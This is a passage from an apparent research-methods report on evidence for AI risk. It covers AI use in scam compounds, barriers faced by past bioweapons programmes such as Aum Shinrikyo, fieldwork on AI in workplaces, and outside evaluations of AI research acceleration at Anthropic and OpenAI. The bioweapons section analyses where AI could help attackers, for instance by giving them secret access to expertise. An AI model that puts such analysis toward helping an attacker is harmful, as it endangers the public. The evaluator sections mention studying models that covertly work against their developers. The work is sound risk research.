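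The case is much less informative about harm to the people who received the messages. OpenAI estimates from the scammers' own words that the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Users mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but the company could not verify this and does not know the total. As with other threat reports, it is unclear how typical the case is.

### Where the accounts agree

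The interviews, the software and the account records all indicate that scam compounds routinely use AI to translate and write messages. Each source could be wrong, but probably for a different reason. A former worker might call any chatbot "ChatGPT", a function in the code might go unused, and the network OpenAI caught might be unusual. Together, the sources are therefore much stronger evidence of adoption than any one of them alone. The compounds' use of AI also goes further than the experiments that romance scammers describe on forums.

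Associated Press' *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) reports a large investigation that included leaked files and interviews with 58 victims and about three dozen current and former scammers. The leaked files are separate evidence, but the article's findings on AI software come from the joint work with C4ADS, so treating the two publications as independent on that point would count the same evidence twice.

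The sources also agree that compounds still depend on people. The migration agency's caseload of trafficked workers is growing, and satellite images show at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown in autumn 2025. The caseload may be growing because charities are finding more victims, and some of the new sites may replace ones that closed. Still, gangs probably wouldn't build so many compounds if AI had made the workers unnecessary.

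However, these methods, even combined, would miss an operation that had replaced all its workers with AI. There would be no survivors to interview and no compound to photograph, and if the operation ran a downloadable model on its own computers, no AI company would have records of it. Researchers would have to start from the victims, for example by collecting their chat logs and checking whether one "person" had been writing to far more people at once than a human could.

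### Where they seem to disagree

Gressel's interviewees said they were under strict instructions to avoid Chinese AI models, for fear of government surveillance. C4ADS found that CloudSeven could call more than 20 models and model providers, including Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Both findings can be true, because the interviewees described what managers allowed workers to use, while CloudSeven's code lists every model a customer could choose. The two studies may also have covered different compounds.

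The sources also differ on who the gangs recruit. Di Girolamo argues that AI translation lets them recruit workers regardless of language skills. But in Associated Press' *UN Warns of Growing Trafficking Pipeline to Online Scam Centers* (2026), the head of the UN's migration agency describes recruits who often speak English very well and have degrees. English speakers may be more likely to reach an international agency for help, which would make them overrepresented in its caseload. Gangs may also still want educated workers for the harder conversations. Interviewers could test Di Girolamo's claim by recording every survivor's languages and date of recruitment, then checking whether people without English became more common after compounds adopted AI.

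The sources appear to differ most on the number of targets. The Associated Press reported that Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man held in a compound in Myanmar, smuggled out records showing that he had targeted about 50,000 people in a month. Okindo approached dozens of people a week, and OpenAI estimated hundreds of targets for an entire network.

These figures count different things. If Koorimannil worked 12 hours a day for 30 days, he reached a new person every 26 seconds, so most of the 50,000 could not have received much more than an opening message. OpenAI's figure includes only people mentioned in ChatGPT conversations, and a worker might turn to ChatGPT only after someone replies. Thirty of Gressel's 34 interviewees reported using VPNs, which hide a user's location, so OpenAI may not have linked every account to the network. In an earlier romance scam case, OpenAI acknowledged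 that it could not fully see how and where the scammers had used the messages.

In another case, OpenAI estimated that a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). A risk case that cited this estimate alongside the Cambodian figure would be comparing people who lost money with people who received messages.

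### Why nobody knows the added losses

To estimate how much harm AI adds, researchers need to know what the same gangs would have stolen without it. At the Associated Press's request, TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, examined the scammers who bought the AI tools and found that they had taken in tens of millions of dollars. That figure is their total income, so it doesn't measure how much the tools added.

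National statistics also cannot isolate AI's effect. Americans reported losing $1.3 billion to romance scams in 2025, at least 14 percent more than the year before, according to Federal Trade Commission figures reported in Fortune (2026). These figures do not show that AI caused the increase, because gangs may have hired more people or victims may have become more willing to report. The comparison with 2024 could also miss much of AI's effect, since some compounds were already using ChatGPT daily by late that year.

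Studies of the scams themselves also have trouble isolating AI's effect. *Anansi* (2026) used AI agents to pose as targets of job scams, collected the scammers' wallet addresses and traced more than $12 million in losses. This is good evidence of money lost, but it doesn't show what AI contributed to the scams. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) found that scam messages designed to get a reply rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT became widely available. The researchers could not tell which messages a model had written, so they could not measure its influence.

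The experiment compared an AI working alone with an amateur working alone, but compounds mostly use AI to help experienced workers. The ratio of 46 to 18 therefore doesn't show that AI makes scams 2.5 times as profitable. Nobody has measured the relevant uplift, which is the difference ChatGPT makes to an experienced worker's results.

A natural experiment might provide an estimate of how much one scam tool added to the income of the gangs that bought it. *Before the First Click* (Kolobrodova, 2026) reports that the C4ADS investigation led OpenAI to cut off the tool's access to its models. TRM Labs has already traced payments to buyers of such tools, so it could use a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change in these gangs' income after the cutoff with the change for gangs that had not bought the tool.

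This estimate would be too low if buyers switched to another model within days, which some of these products make easy. It would also be misleading if police raided more of the buyers' compounds that month. A second comparison could use the dates when gangs first paid for the software, since some sellers take cryptocurrency, which leaves a public record of the payment. But a gang may buy software because it is already growing, so its income might have risen anyway.

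Even a good estimate of this kind would measure the gangs' income rather than how much they add to society's total losses, because some victims might otherwise have lost their money to a different scammer.

### Protecting informants and investigators

Gangs can retaliate against people who study them, and an investigator may give himself away by visiting their website. Kolobrodova describes four risks that C4ADS staff assessed before their investigation began. A website can recognise a computer by its combination of settings, and an office's internet address can reveal that a nonprofit is visiting. The software or web pages under study may contain malicious code. An investigator's ordinary browsing can also get mixed up with the investigation. Using a separate computer and internet connection reduces all four risks, provided the investigator sets them up before the first visit.

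Informants are in much greater danger. Koorimannil described supervisors walking between the desks with electric batons. Another man, known as Red Bull, was working in a compound in Laos when he contacted a WIRED journalist. He recorded 100 minutes of video while scrolling through the compound's WhatsApp conversations, and WIRED turned the video into 4,000 pages of chat logs. The logs show daily life in the compound minute by minute, in far more detail than anyone could remember afterwards. He eventually got home to India, but he could have been caught at any time, and an ethics committee would be right to reject a study that asked a captive to do the same.

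Gressel and colleagues avoided this danger by speaking only to people who were already safe. They replaced or blurred identifying details and kept their notes on encrypted or offline devices. Survivors describe a compound as it was when they left, so their accounts of its software may be out of date. Speaking only to people who are safe is still the right choice for most studies, and regularly interviewing newly released people would keep the accounts fairly current.

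AI companies' responses to scams can also put the workers at risk. If a company published the exact words of someone planning an escape, compound managers might recognise the writer. OpenAI described those conversations only in general terms. Banning accounts protects potential victims, but workers who lose their translation tool may miss their quotas, and survivors report threats of violence for missing quotas. A company that finds signs of forced labour should therefore consider contacting an anti-trafficking organisation before closing the accounts.

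## Learning about rare attacks from past weapons programmes

Scam compounds employ so many people that researchers could interview 145 insiders, but no comparable workforce exists for attacks meant to kill thousands of people with a disease. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek counted only two known attempts by people outside governments to make biological weapons and release them into the air, one by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s and one by whoever posted anthrax letters to American journalists and politicians in 2001. Researchers therefore rely on histories of past programmes and on interviews with people who worked in them.

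Evidence from past biological weapons programmes arrives late. The United States ended its programme in 1969, but very little was known about such programmes from 1972 until a Soviet scientist defected in 1989, according to a book review from the Arms Control Association. An analyst who asked in 1985 how hard these weapons were to make would have lacked evidence from the Soviet programme, the largest of them.

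### Interviewing former weapons scientists

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University wrote *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) after more than a decade of research, including two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan on the former Soviet programme. She and Kathleen Vogel, then at Cornell University, also recorded an oral history of the Soviet and American programmes, interviewing technicians, managers and administrators as well as scientists.

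She describes one of these interviews in a podcast episode, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. Soon after the 2001 letters, she asked a Russian scientist whether terrorists could make such a weapon, and he thought it would be easy. She then asked him to take her through every stage. At each one he named knowledge, equipment or colleagues the terrorists would need, and by the end he had decided it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way.

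This technique brings out knowledge that experts no longer notice they have. It may also make them more likely to call a task hard, because almost any job sounds harder when someone lists all the steps. Interviewers could check for this by asking the same questions about projects that amateurs are known to have completed.

Much of what the scientists had stopped noticing was tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives an example from physics. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of the quality of sapphire. Western scientists could not match them and suspected they were invented. Later a Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory and showed that the trick was to grease a thread with oil from human skin. The British still needed about a year to get the same results.

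Weapons scientists had similar trouble. One Soviet institute sent another about 400 pages of documentation for a weapon. The second institute tried to make the weapon for two years without success, and succeeded only after three more years with the original developers on site. American scientists told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had worked for about two decades before they felt they knew enough.

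People mostly pass on tacit knowledge by working side by side, so it matters how a programme is organised. In the article *Barriers to bioweapons*, which preceded the book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued that a programme can gather the right information and experts and still fail. Secrecy makes failure more likely. Managers keep teams apart so that nobody knows too much, but this also stops someone with a problem from finding the colleague who has solved it. They also tend to promote people they trust over people who are good at the work, as in South Africa's programme, where a dentist ran one of the facilities.

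The interviews also changed her mind about policy. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States funded weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not sell their skills abroad. She initially agreed with this, but later found that at some institutes the important knowledge belonged to a whole team, and that paying the team to stay together preserved that knowledge.

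Vogel also studied the people who assess the threat. Her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, which she presented at Georgia Tech in 2013, draws on interviews with people in US intelligence. Its cases include Soviet work on anthrax, Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories and two experiments in synthetic genomics. According to Patel's write-up of the talk, Vogel argued that analysts concentrate on written knowledge and forget tacit knowledge. Vogel had also studied a New York laboratory where a visiting researcher from Belgium spent about a year learning one technique, which he could do there but couldn't repeat when he got home.

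### What former cult members told Danzig

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. That year it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000. Before that it had repeatedly tried to use biological weapons, apparently without harming anyone.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, is the main study of why those attempts failed. Fox News reported that, from 2008, Japanese authorities let the researchers interview senior Aum members in prison. Earlier analysts, such as Rosenau (2001) in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, had much less evidence. Bleek writes that apparently nobody had questioned the key members in detail about the biological programme, because the authorities were more interested in the chemical one, which had killed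 people.

*New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reprints the main observations of the CNAS study. The cult's leaders did most of the important work themselves, which kept the programme secret but shut out people with useful skills. The cult's hierarchy made it easy to start and fund a programme but gave control to people with poor judgement. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (CNAS, 2011) adds that these leaders often exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara.

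The police barely pursued the cult, yet they disrupted it several times. In 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. It resumed its weapons work two years later, and neither accidents nor failed attacks discouraged it for long. Danzig and colleagues conclude that a group's failures may be a warning of later success.

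The most useful comparison is between the cult's chemical and biological programmes. Both had the same founder and faced the same police, but only the chemical one killed anyone, so bad management cannot fully explain the biological programme's failure. Danzig thinks growing bacteria takes skill learned through practice, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The comparison is good evidence that this tacit knowledge matters, although the cult's chemists may also have been better suited to their task, since its chief biologist had trained in a different branch of biology.

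The members interviewed were recalling events from about 15 years earlier, and those on death row may have wanted their own part to look small or incompetent. Danzig and colleagues acknowledge that gaps remain even in hindsight. Bleek's account is not an independent check, because he worked on the early stages of the study. Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018, so researchers can no longer question them.

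### How much a few failures can show

*Barriers to Bioweapons* compares the American and Soviet programmes with those of Iraq, South Africa and Aum. It attributes their results to three internal factors, such as management style, and five external ones, such as foreign help and political support. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of eight factors, especially when the failed programmes had problems with several of them at once.

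The political scientist Jacques Hymans raises a related objection in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a published discussion of the book. He asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if it was so badly run. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that some directors and politicians found ways around the system. That may be true, but it makes her theory harder to test, because almost any success could be put down to an able director.

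Hymans also complains that the book never clearly defines success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points to a footnote that defines it as making a weapon that can cause mass casualties. By that standard, the American and Soviet programmes succeeded and the other three failed. But South Africa's programme did what its government had asked by supplying death squads with weapons for assassinations.

The definition matters because armies want more from a weapon than terrorists do. An army needs predictable effects and has to protect its own troops, so Hymans suspects that killing large numbers of civilians may be easier than building a weapon an army would accept. The two decades that the American scientists described should therefore not go straight into a threat model for a terrorist group. Danzig and colleagues' rule of thumb is that terrorists need months to make biological weapons, but Aum spent years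 trying and failed, so that figure isn't well supported either.

The failures of Iraq, South Africa and Aum are weak evidence about how likely such programmes are to succeed, even if we treat them as three independent attempts with the same chance of success. By the arithmetic used earlier for forum threads, three failures rule out only success rates above about 63 percent. Hardly anyone thinks the true rate is that high, but the evidence for a lower rate has to come from the details of why the programmes failed.

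It is also unclear how typical these cases are. Members of a secret programme usually talk about it only after it has collapsed or the police have arrested them, so a well-run programme that is still going would not appear in the record. A group that gave up after a month probably wouldn't either. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, and the FBI blamed a scientist at a US Army laboratory. The failures of outsiders such as Aum are a poor guide to what a trained insider could do.

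### What an AI would have to supply

These histories are more useful for building a threat model than for estimating a probability. They show where real programmes got stuck, and an analyst can ask whether an AI system would have helped at each of those points.

AI might help attackers most by letting them get expertise while keeping their plans secret. Any specialist Aum recruited could have gone to the police, so its leaders did the work themselves and did it badly. A group with a capable AI model could get specialist advice without telling another person. A company running the model might still report the group, but that risk largely disappears if the group can download the model. This could change the threat more than better access to documents would, since the Soviet institute already had 400 pages of them.

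That institute lacked an explanation of why something that worked elsewhere did not work there. To provide one, an AI would have to diagnose the problem from whatever its users noticed and thought to mention. A benchmark that supplies all the relevant facts in the question doesn't test this.

AI would probably help less with the cult's other problems. The leaders who exaggerated their progress to Asahara could have given a chatbot the same false reports. A chatbot also can't stop a group from panicking about the police, though faster work would give the police less time to raid it.

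Suppose a plot has to get through five stages, with a 20 percent chance of passing each one it reaches. Its overall chance of success is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. Help that guaranteed success at one stage would make the plot five times as likely to succeed, while help that doubled the chance at every stage would make it 32 times as likely. A risk case based only on finding one decisive barrier can therefore miss most of the danger.

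It is hard to learn about the later stages from history because a group that fails early never properly reaches them. Bleek thinks Aum would probably have failed at several later points even if it had got past its first obstacle. His judgement is sensible, but it rests partly on what he thinks would have happened.

The histories also suggest that public warnings can affect how many groups try to build these weapons. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that his group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept warning that they were easy to make. After his own failures, Asahara suspected that the American warnings were a trick to waste terrorists' time. Public claims that AI has made these weapons easy to make could therefore encourage attempts, whether or not the claims are true.

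### Whether AI can pass on tacit knowledge

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge. Their first example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. From this and other cases, they list the elements of success in technical projects and argue that language models can describe these elements in words. They also questioned three models from 2024 about a laboratory task relevant to dangerous viruses, and judged their guidance accurate. They conclude that such models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

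The Norwegian's bomb is weaker evidence than it looks. It was a chemical project, as was Aum's successful work, so it fits Danzig's view that chemistry is the easier route. Brent and McKelvey also chose a man who succeeded, and to learn how often people manage such work, they would need to count those who tried and gave up.

Their conversations with the models also do not show that a reader could carry out the instructions. In the Active Site trial, newer models did not significantly raise novices' completion rate.

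On the main question, though, Brent and McKelvey have a good point, because "tacit" covers two kinds of knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself uses this distinction, which comes from the sociologist Harry Collins. Some tacit knowledge could be put into words but normally passes from person to person, while some is too complex or unconscious to explain at all. The trick with skin oil is the first kind. It fits in one sentence, and an AI could pass it on if anyone had written it down. Some of what the British scientists learned in their year of practice was probably the second kind. The histories rarely show which kind a failed programme lacked, so we cannot tell from them how much of the barrier AI would remove.

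Discussing AI on the podcast when ChatGPT was still fairly new, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that a tool is dangerous only in the hands of someone who can use it. Libya and Iraq both acquired equipment for enriching uranium, but nobody there knew how to use it, and inspectors later found it still in its crates. This is a good reason to test AI together with its likely users. The comparison is limited, though, because a chatbot can teach its user things that enrichment equipment can't.

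She also doubted that a machine could learn to judge by eye whether cells were healthy. Today's models accept photographs, so researchers could test this on harmless samples. The Belfer Center at Harvard already lists replacing tacit knowledge as something language models can help with. Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) were more cautious and named tacit knowledge as one reason the risk is hard to measure.

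The historical record could provide a more direct test. Researchers with security clearance could take a point at which a programme went wrong, give a current model only what the participants knew at the time, and ask what the participants should do next. If the model regularly identified the mistake, that kind of mistake would probably be less of a barrier for a group with access to AI. The results would have to stay confidential. Unpublished cases would work better, because the model's training data may include accounts of Aum. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel may have some unpublished cases, because they ran out of money before they could put all their interviews online.

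## Observing institutions, including AI companies, from the inside

An ethnographer in a hospital, a welfare office or a company can watch people work and ask them about it the same afternoon, whereas historians of weapons programmes depend on what people remember years later. Ethnography therefore suits the study of harm that AI causes without a malicious user.

### How ethnographers study a workplace

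*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel and colleagues, 2008) is a good example of the method, though it predates today's AI tools. It examines a hospital safety check in which nurses were supposed to scan barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband before giving the drug, so that a computer could confirm that they matched. The researchers shadowed nurses at two hospitals, interviewed staff and managers at five, sat in on meetings and analysed records of the warnings that nurses had overridden. They found 15 kinds of workaround. For example, some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on a cart or doorframe and scanned those instead of the wristband. The computer would then record a correct scan even if the nurse went to the wrong bed.

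A researcher first needs permission to enter, usually from senior managers, who may set conditions such as choosing whom the researcher meets, reading the findings before publication, or keeping the organisation's name out of them. Staff may suspect that the researcher works for management, and it can take weeks to win their trust. The need for permission also introduces selection bias, because a hospital that knows its nurses skip the scan is less likely to let a researcher watch.

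Shadowing means following one person through a shift and noting what they do, what they look at and who they ask for help. Interviews work better after some shadowing. A caseworker will probably say yes if a researcher asks whether she checks the AI's summaries. But if the researcher saw her close one after four seconds that morning and asks why, she may explain that she has ten minutes per case and spends them on the phone.

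Manuals, training slides and meeting minutes record the official procedure, which the researcher compares with what people do. When the two differ, the staff aren't always at fault. Koppel and colleagues listed 31 causes of nurses' workarounds, including some that telling them to follow the rules would not have fixed, such as torn drug labels and wristbands that patients had soaked or chewed.

People may behave better while someone is watching. This tends to wear off as they get used to the researcher and have work to finish, which is one reason to stay for months. It also helps to compare what the researcher sees with logs from before the researcher arrived.

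Ethnographers usually stop when further observation no longer turns up new kinds of events or new explanations for them, a point they call saturation. Suppose nurses use a certain workaround for an AI tool on one shift in ten. A researcher who watches 20 shifts has about a 12 percent chance of never seeing it, and after 40 shifts the chance is about 1.5 percent. But if the workaround happens only at night and the researcher watches only by day, they won't see it even after 400 shifts. Before leaving, a careful researcher looks for exceptions, for example by watching a few night shifts or talking to whoever dislikes the tool most.

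### Radiologists who ignored unexplained advice

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed three radiology departments in a large American hospital. Each used an AI tool for a different job: finding breast cancer, finding lung cancer, or judging the age of children's bones. The tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first judgement and came without explanation, which left the radiologists less certain. Only the lung department's radiologists took the time to work out how a result related to what they could see for themselves, and they regularly used the AI's results in their final judgements. Radiologists in the other two departments made their decisions without using the AI's results.

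Advice that staff ignore can cause harm if the hospital is relying on it. For example, a hospital might buy such a tool as a safeguard and stop having a second radiologist read each scan. If the remaining radiologist disregards the tool, the scans no longer get a second check, however accurate the tool was in tests.

The departments belonged to one hospital, so its general policies can't explain why they differed. But the diseases, the tools and perhaps the time available also varied, and three departments are too few to show what caused the difference. The study examined how radiologists reach a judgement, so it also doesn't show which patients fared better, and ignoring a tool protects patients whenever the tool is wrong.

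These tools predate today's language models, which can write out a reason for any answer. A written reason might lead more radiologists to examine the advice, or might persuade them to accept wrong advice. To find out, researchers would have to observe radiologists using the newer tools.

### Screeners who overrode a risk score

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode their tool too, but there the overrides seem to have protected people. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and since 2016 a statistical model has given them a risk score for each report. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment, comparing the scores workers saw with the correct ones. Workers were less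 likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

Records like these can show that workers caught errors, but not how. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) therefore combined four years of decisions with interviews in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. If the county had followed the model alone, its investigation rates for Black and white children would have differed by 20 percent. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 percent. In interviews, the workers said they considered a family's whole situation and allowed for things they believed the model got wrong. The smaller gap shows that their judgement changed the outcome, but it doesn't prove that they investigated the right families.

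The hotline workers could catch errors because they had information that the model lacked, such as what the caller had just told them. A caseworker who sees only an AI's summary of a file has nothing to compare it with. A risk case that relies on a person to catch the AI's mistakes should therefore state what information that person has that the AI lacks. It should also address whether managers punish people for disagreeing with the AI, since that would remove the protection without changing the official procedure.

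When staff often override a tool, they could be ignoring good advice, as the radiologists may have been, or catching bad advice, so the override rate alone does not measure safety.

### Workers who took on more

More recent fieldwork found a change that an experiment with fixed tasks would miss. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They were on site two days a week, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, and interviewed more than 40 people. Ye told Laura Counts in an interview for the university that they began without a hypothesis about whether AI increases or reduces work.

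The researchers found that AI increased people's work in three ways, often without anyone asking them to do more. People took on tasks that a colleague would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so breaks disappeared. They also kept several jobs going at once. Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, quotes the researchers' description of people writing code by hand while an AI produced another version.

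Employees described using AI as exciting in the moment, but looking back over longer periods, some said they felt busier and less able to switch off. A diary study that recorded only mood during use would have missed this strain.

Ye suggests that constant switching and too little rest can impair judgement and increase errors. This is plausible, and would be a serious problem if the tired person were responsible for checking the AI's work. But the published findings describe how people worked and felt, and don't include how many mistakes they made. The study also had no comparison company, and a growing firm can get busier for reasons other than AI. Researchers could test the link with errors by comparing the faults in work that people approved on their busiest days with those in work approved on quieter days.

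Ethnography is better for studying daily habits than rare accidents, because even eight months on site leaves gaps. With observation on two working days in five, an incident that happened three times during the study, on random days, had a 22 percent chance (0.6³) of happening only on days when nobody was observing. The chance of missing it was even higher because an observer can't be in every room.

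### Anthropic's study of its own engineers

AI companies are useful places to do fieldwork because their staff often use the newest models before anyone else. In December 2025 Anthropic published *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, which combined a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, 53 interviews and 200,000 records of staff using its coding agent, Claude Code. On average, people reported using Claude for about 60 percent of their work and being 50 percent more productive. Most thought they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work to Claude. Staff estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have happened, which resembles the expansion that Ranganathan and Ye saw.

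The three methods support different claims. Between February and August 2025, the number of steps Claude typically took in a row without human input roughly doubled, from about 10 to about 21. This increase supports what staff said about delegating more, but the logs can't confirm the 50 percent figure because they don't show how long the work would have taken without Claude. Staff could also be mistaken about their speed, as METR's experienced programmers were when they felt faster with AI but were slower.

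Some engineers worried in interviews that they were losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work. They also said they asked colleagues fewer questions because they asked Claude first. If both things continue, a company could still require a person to review all code, yet have fewer and fewer reviewers who can spot a subtle fault. The interviews show only that people feared this. Anthropic could test whether it is happening by putting known faults into practice code and tracking how many its reviewers find each year.

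The main weakness is that a company was asking its own employees about its own product. The employees may have wanted to sound enthusiastic, or avoided admitting to skipping a review. Outside interviewers could have offered them more protection.

### A staff survey as safety evidence

Anthropic has also used a staff survey as evidence that a model was safe. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. In a review published in May, METR found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because too few people had taken part, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were framed badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

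To see how much each of these problems matters, suppose a company asks 16 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and nobody says yes. Even if the 16 were a random sample, as many as 17 percent of all staff might think it could. If the company had miscounted and only 15 had answered, that limit would rise only to 18 percent. But outsiders can't see the answers and have to rely on the company to summarise them correctly. The question itself is a bigger problem, because a model might double the speed of research without being able to replace anybody, and every employee could then truthfully answer no. METR made a similar criticism of the report's overall argument, which left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

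METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. The tests are good evidence, but the lack of public reports is weaker because a company that had automated its research might well keep that secret.

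Later surveys had similar problems. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions a productivity figure Anthropic reported for a newer model, and suggests a third party should survey or interview the staff instead. Employees would find it easier to be frank with a third party, but this would not help them judge their own speed accurately.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

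From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. The study was closer to an audit than an ethnography, because METR had a question from the start and worked mainly from records and interviews. But METR could compare what Anthropic had published with its private documents and its staff's accounts.

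In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. The published sentence was accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but suggested that they might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

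METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the METR team agreed, and they would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. The index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

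The interviews helped METR interpret the index, though interviewees gave different accounts of the speed-up. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but staff did not agree on the share.

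In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, staff estimated that the best internal model sped up their work about twelve times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the estimate fits the finding of doubled progress better than it seems. Progress depends on computing power as well as better algorithms, so if AI has doubled overall progress through algorithms alone, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the increase in labour must be the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra then raises the figure to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner.

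Ten is close to twelve, but this only weakly supports the poll. The calculation depends heavily on the weight given to labour. At a weight of 0.5, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes about 6 times the labour, compared with 4.6 times at a weight of 0.6. The staff who picked a number in Slack may also have meant quite different things by it.

### What METR could not publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and its reason for removing this evidence was that it could help competitors move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

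For a risk case, that makes the headline figure closer to expert testimony than to a published experiment. Readers can check the index but must trust METR's judgement on the rest. Even people who had seen the evidence were unsure what it meant, so readers might well disagree with METR if they could see it. Anthropic could reduce this problem by letting a second evaluator or a government body read the full version and say publicly whether it reached the same conclusion.

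The company also controlled part of the scope. Midway through, it dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on this and told readers about the change. A risk case that depends on how much computing power a company devotes to safety would need that evidence from another source.

### Resident evaluators

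METR's work led to a longer arrangement with Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

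The case for putting evaluators inside a company resembles the case for ethnography. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures and norms around a model as much as on the model itself. A test of the finished product can't show whether the company's monitors cover every use, or what staff do when an alarm goes off. It also comes after employees have used the model internally, often for a long time.

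OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements with four organisations, which the company announced in November. Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training based on rewards. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.

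OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to more people.

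Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them but is not on the approved list. An employee who wants to report that colleagues skip a safety check is unlikely to continue under those conditions. In a typical ethnography, the researcher would hear about the skipped check over lunch and promise not to reveal who mentioned it.

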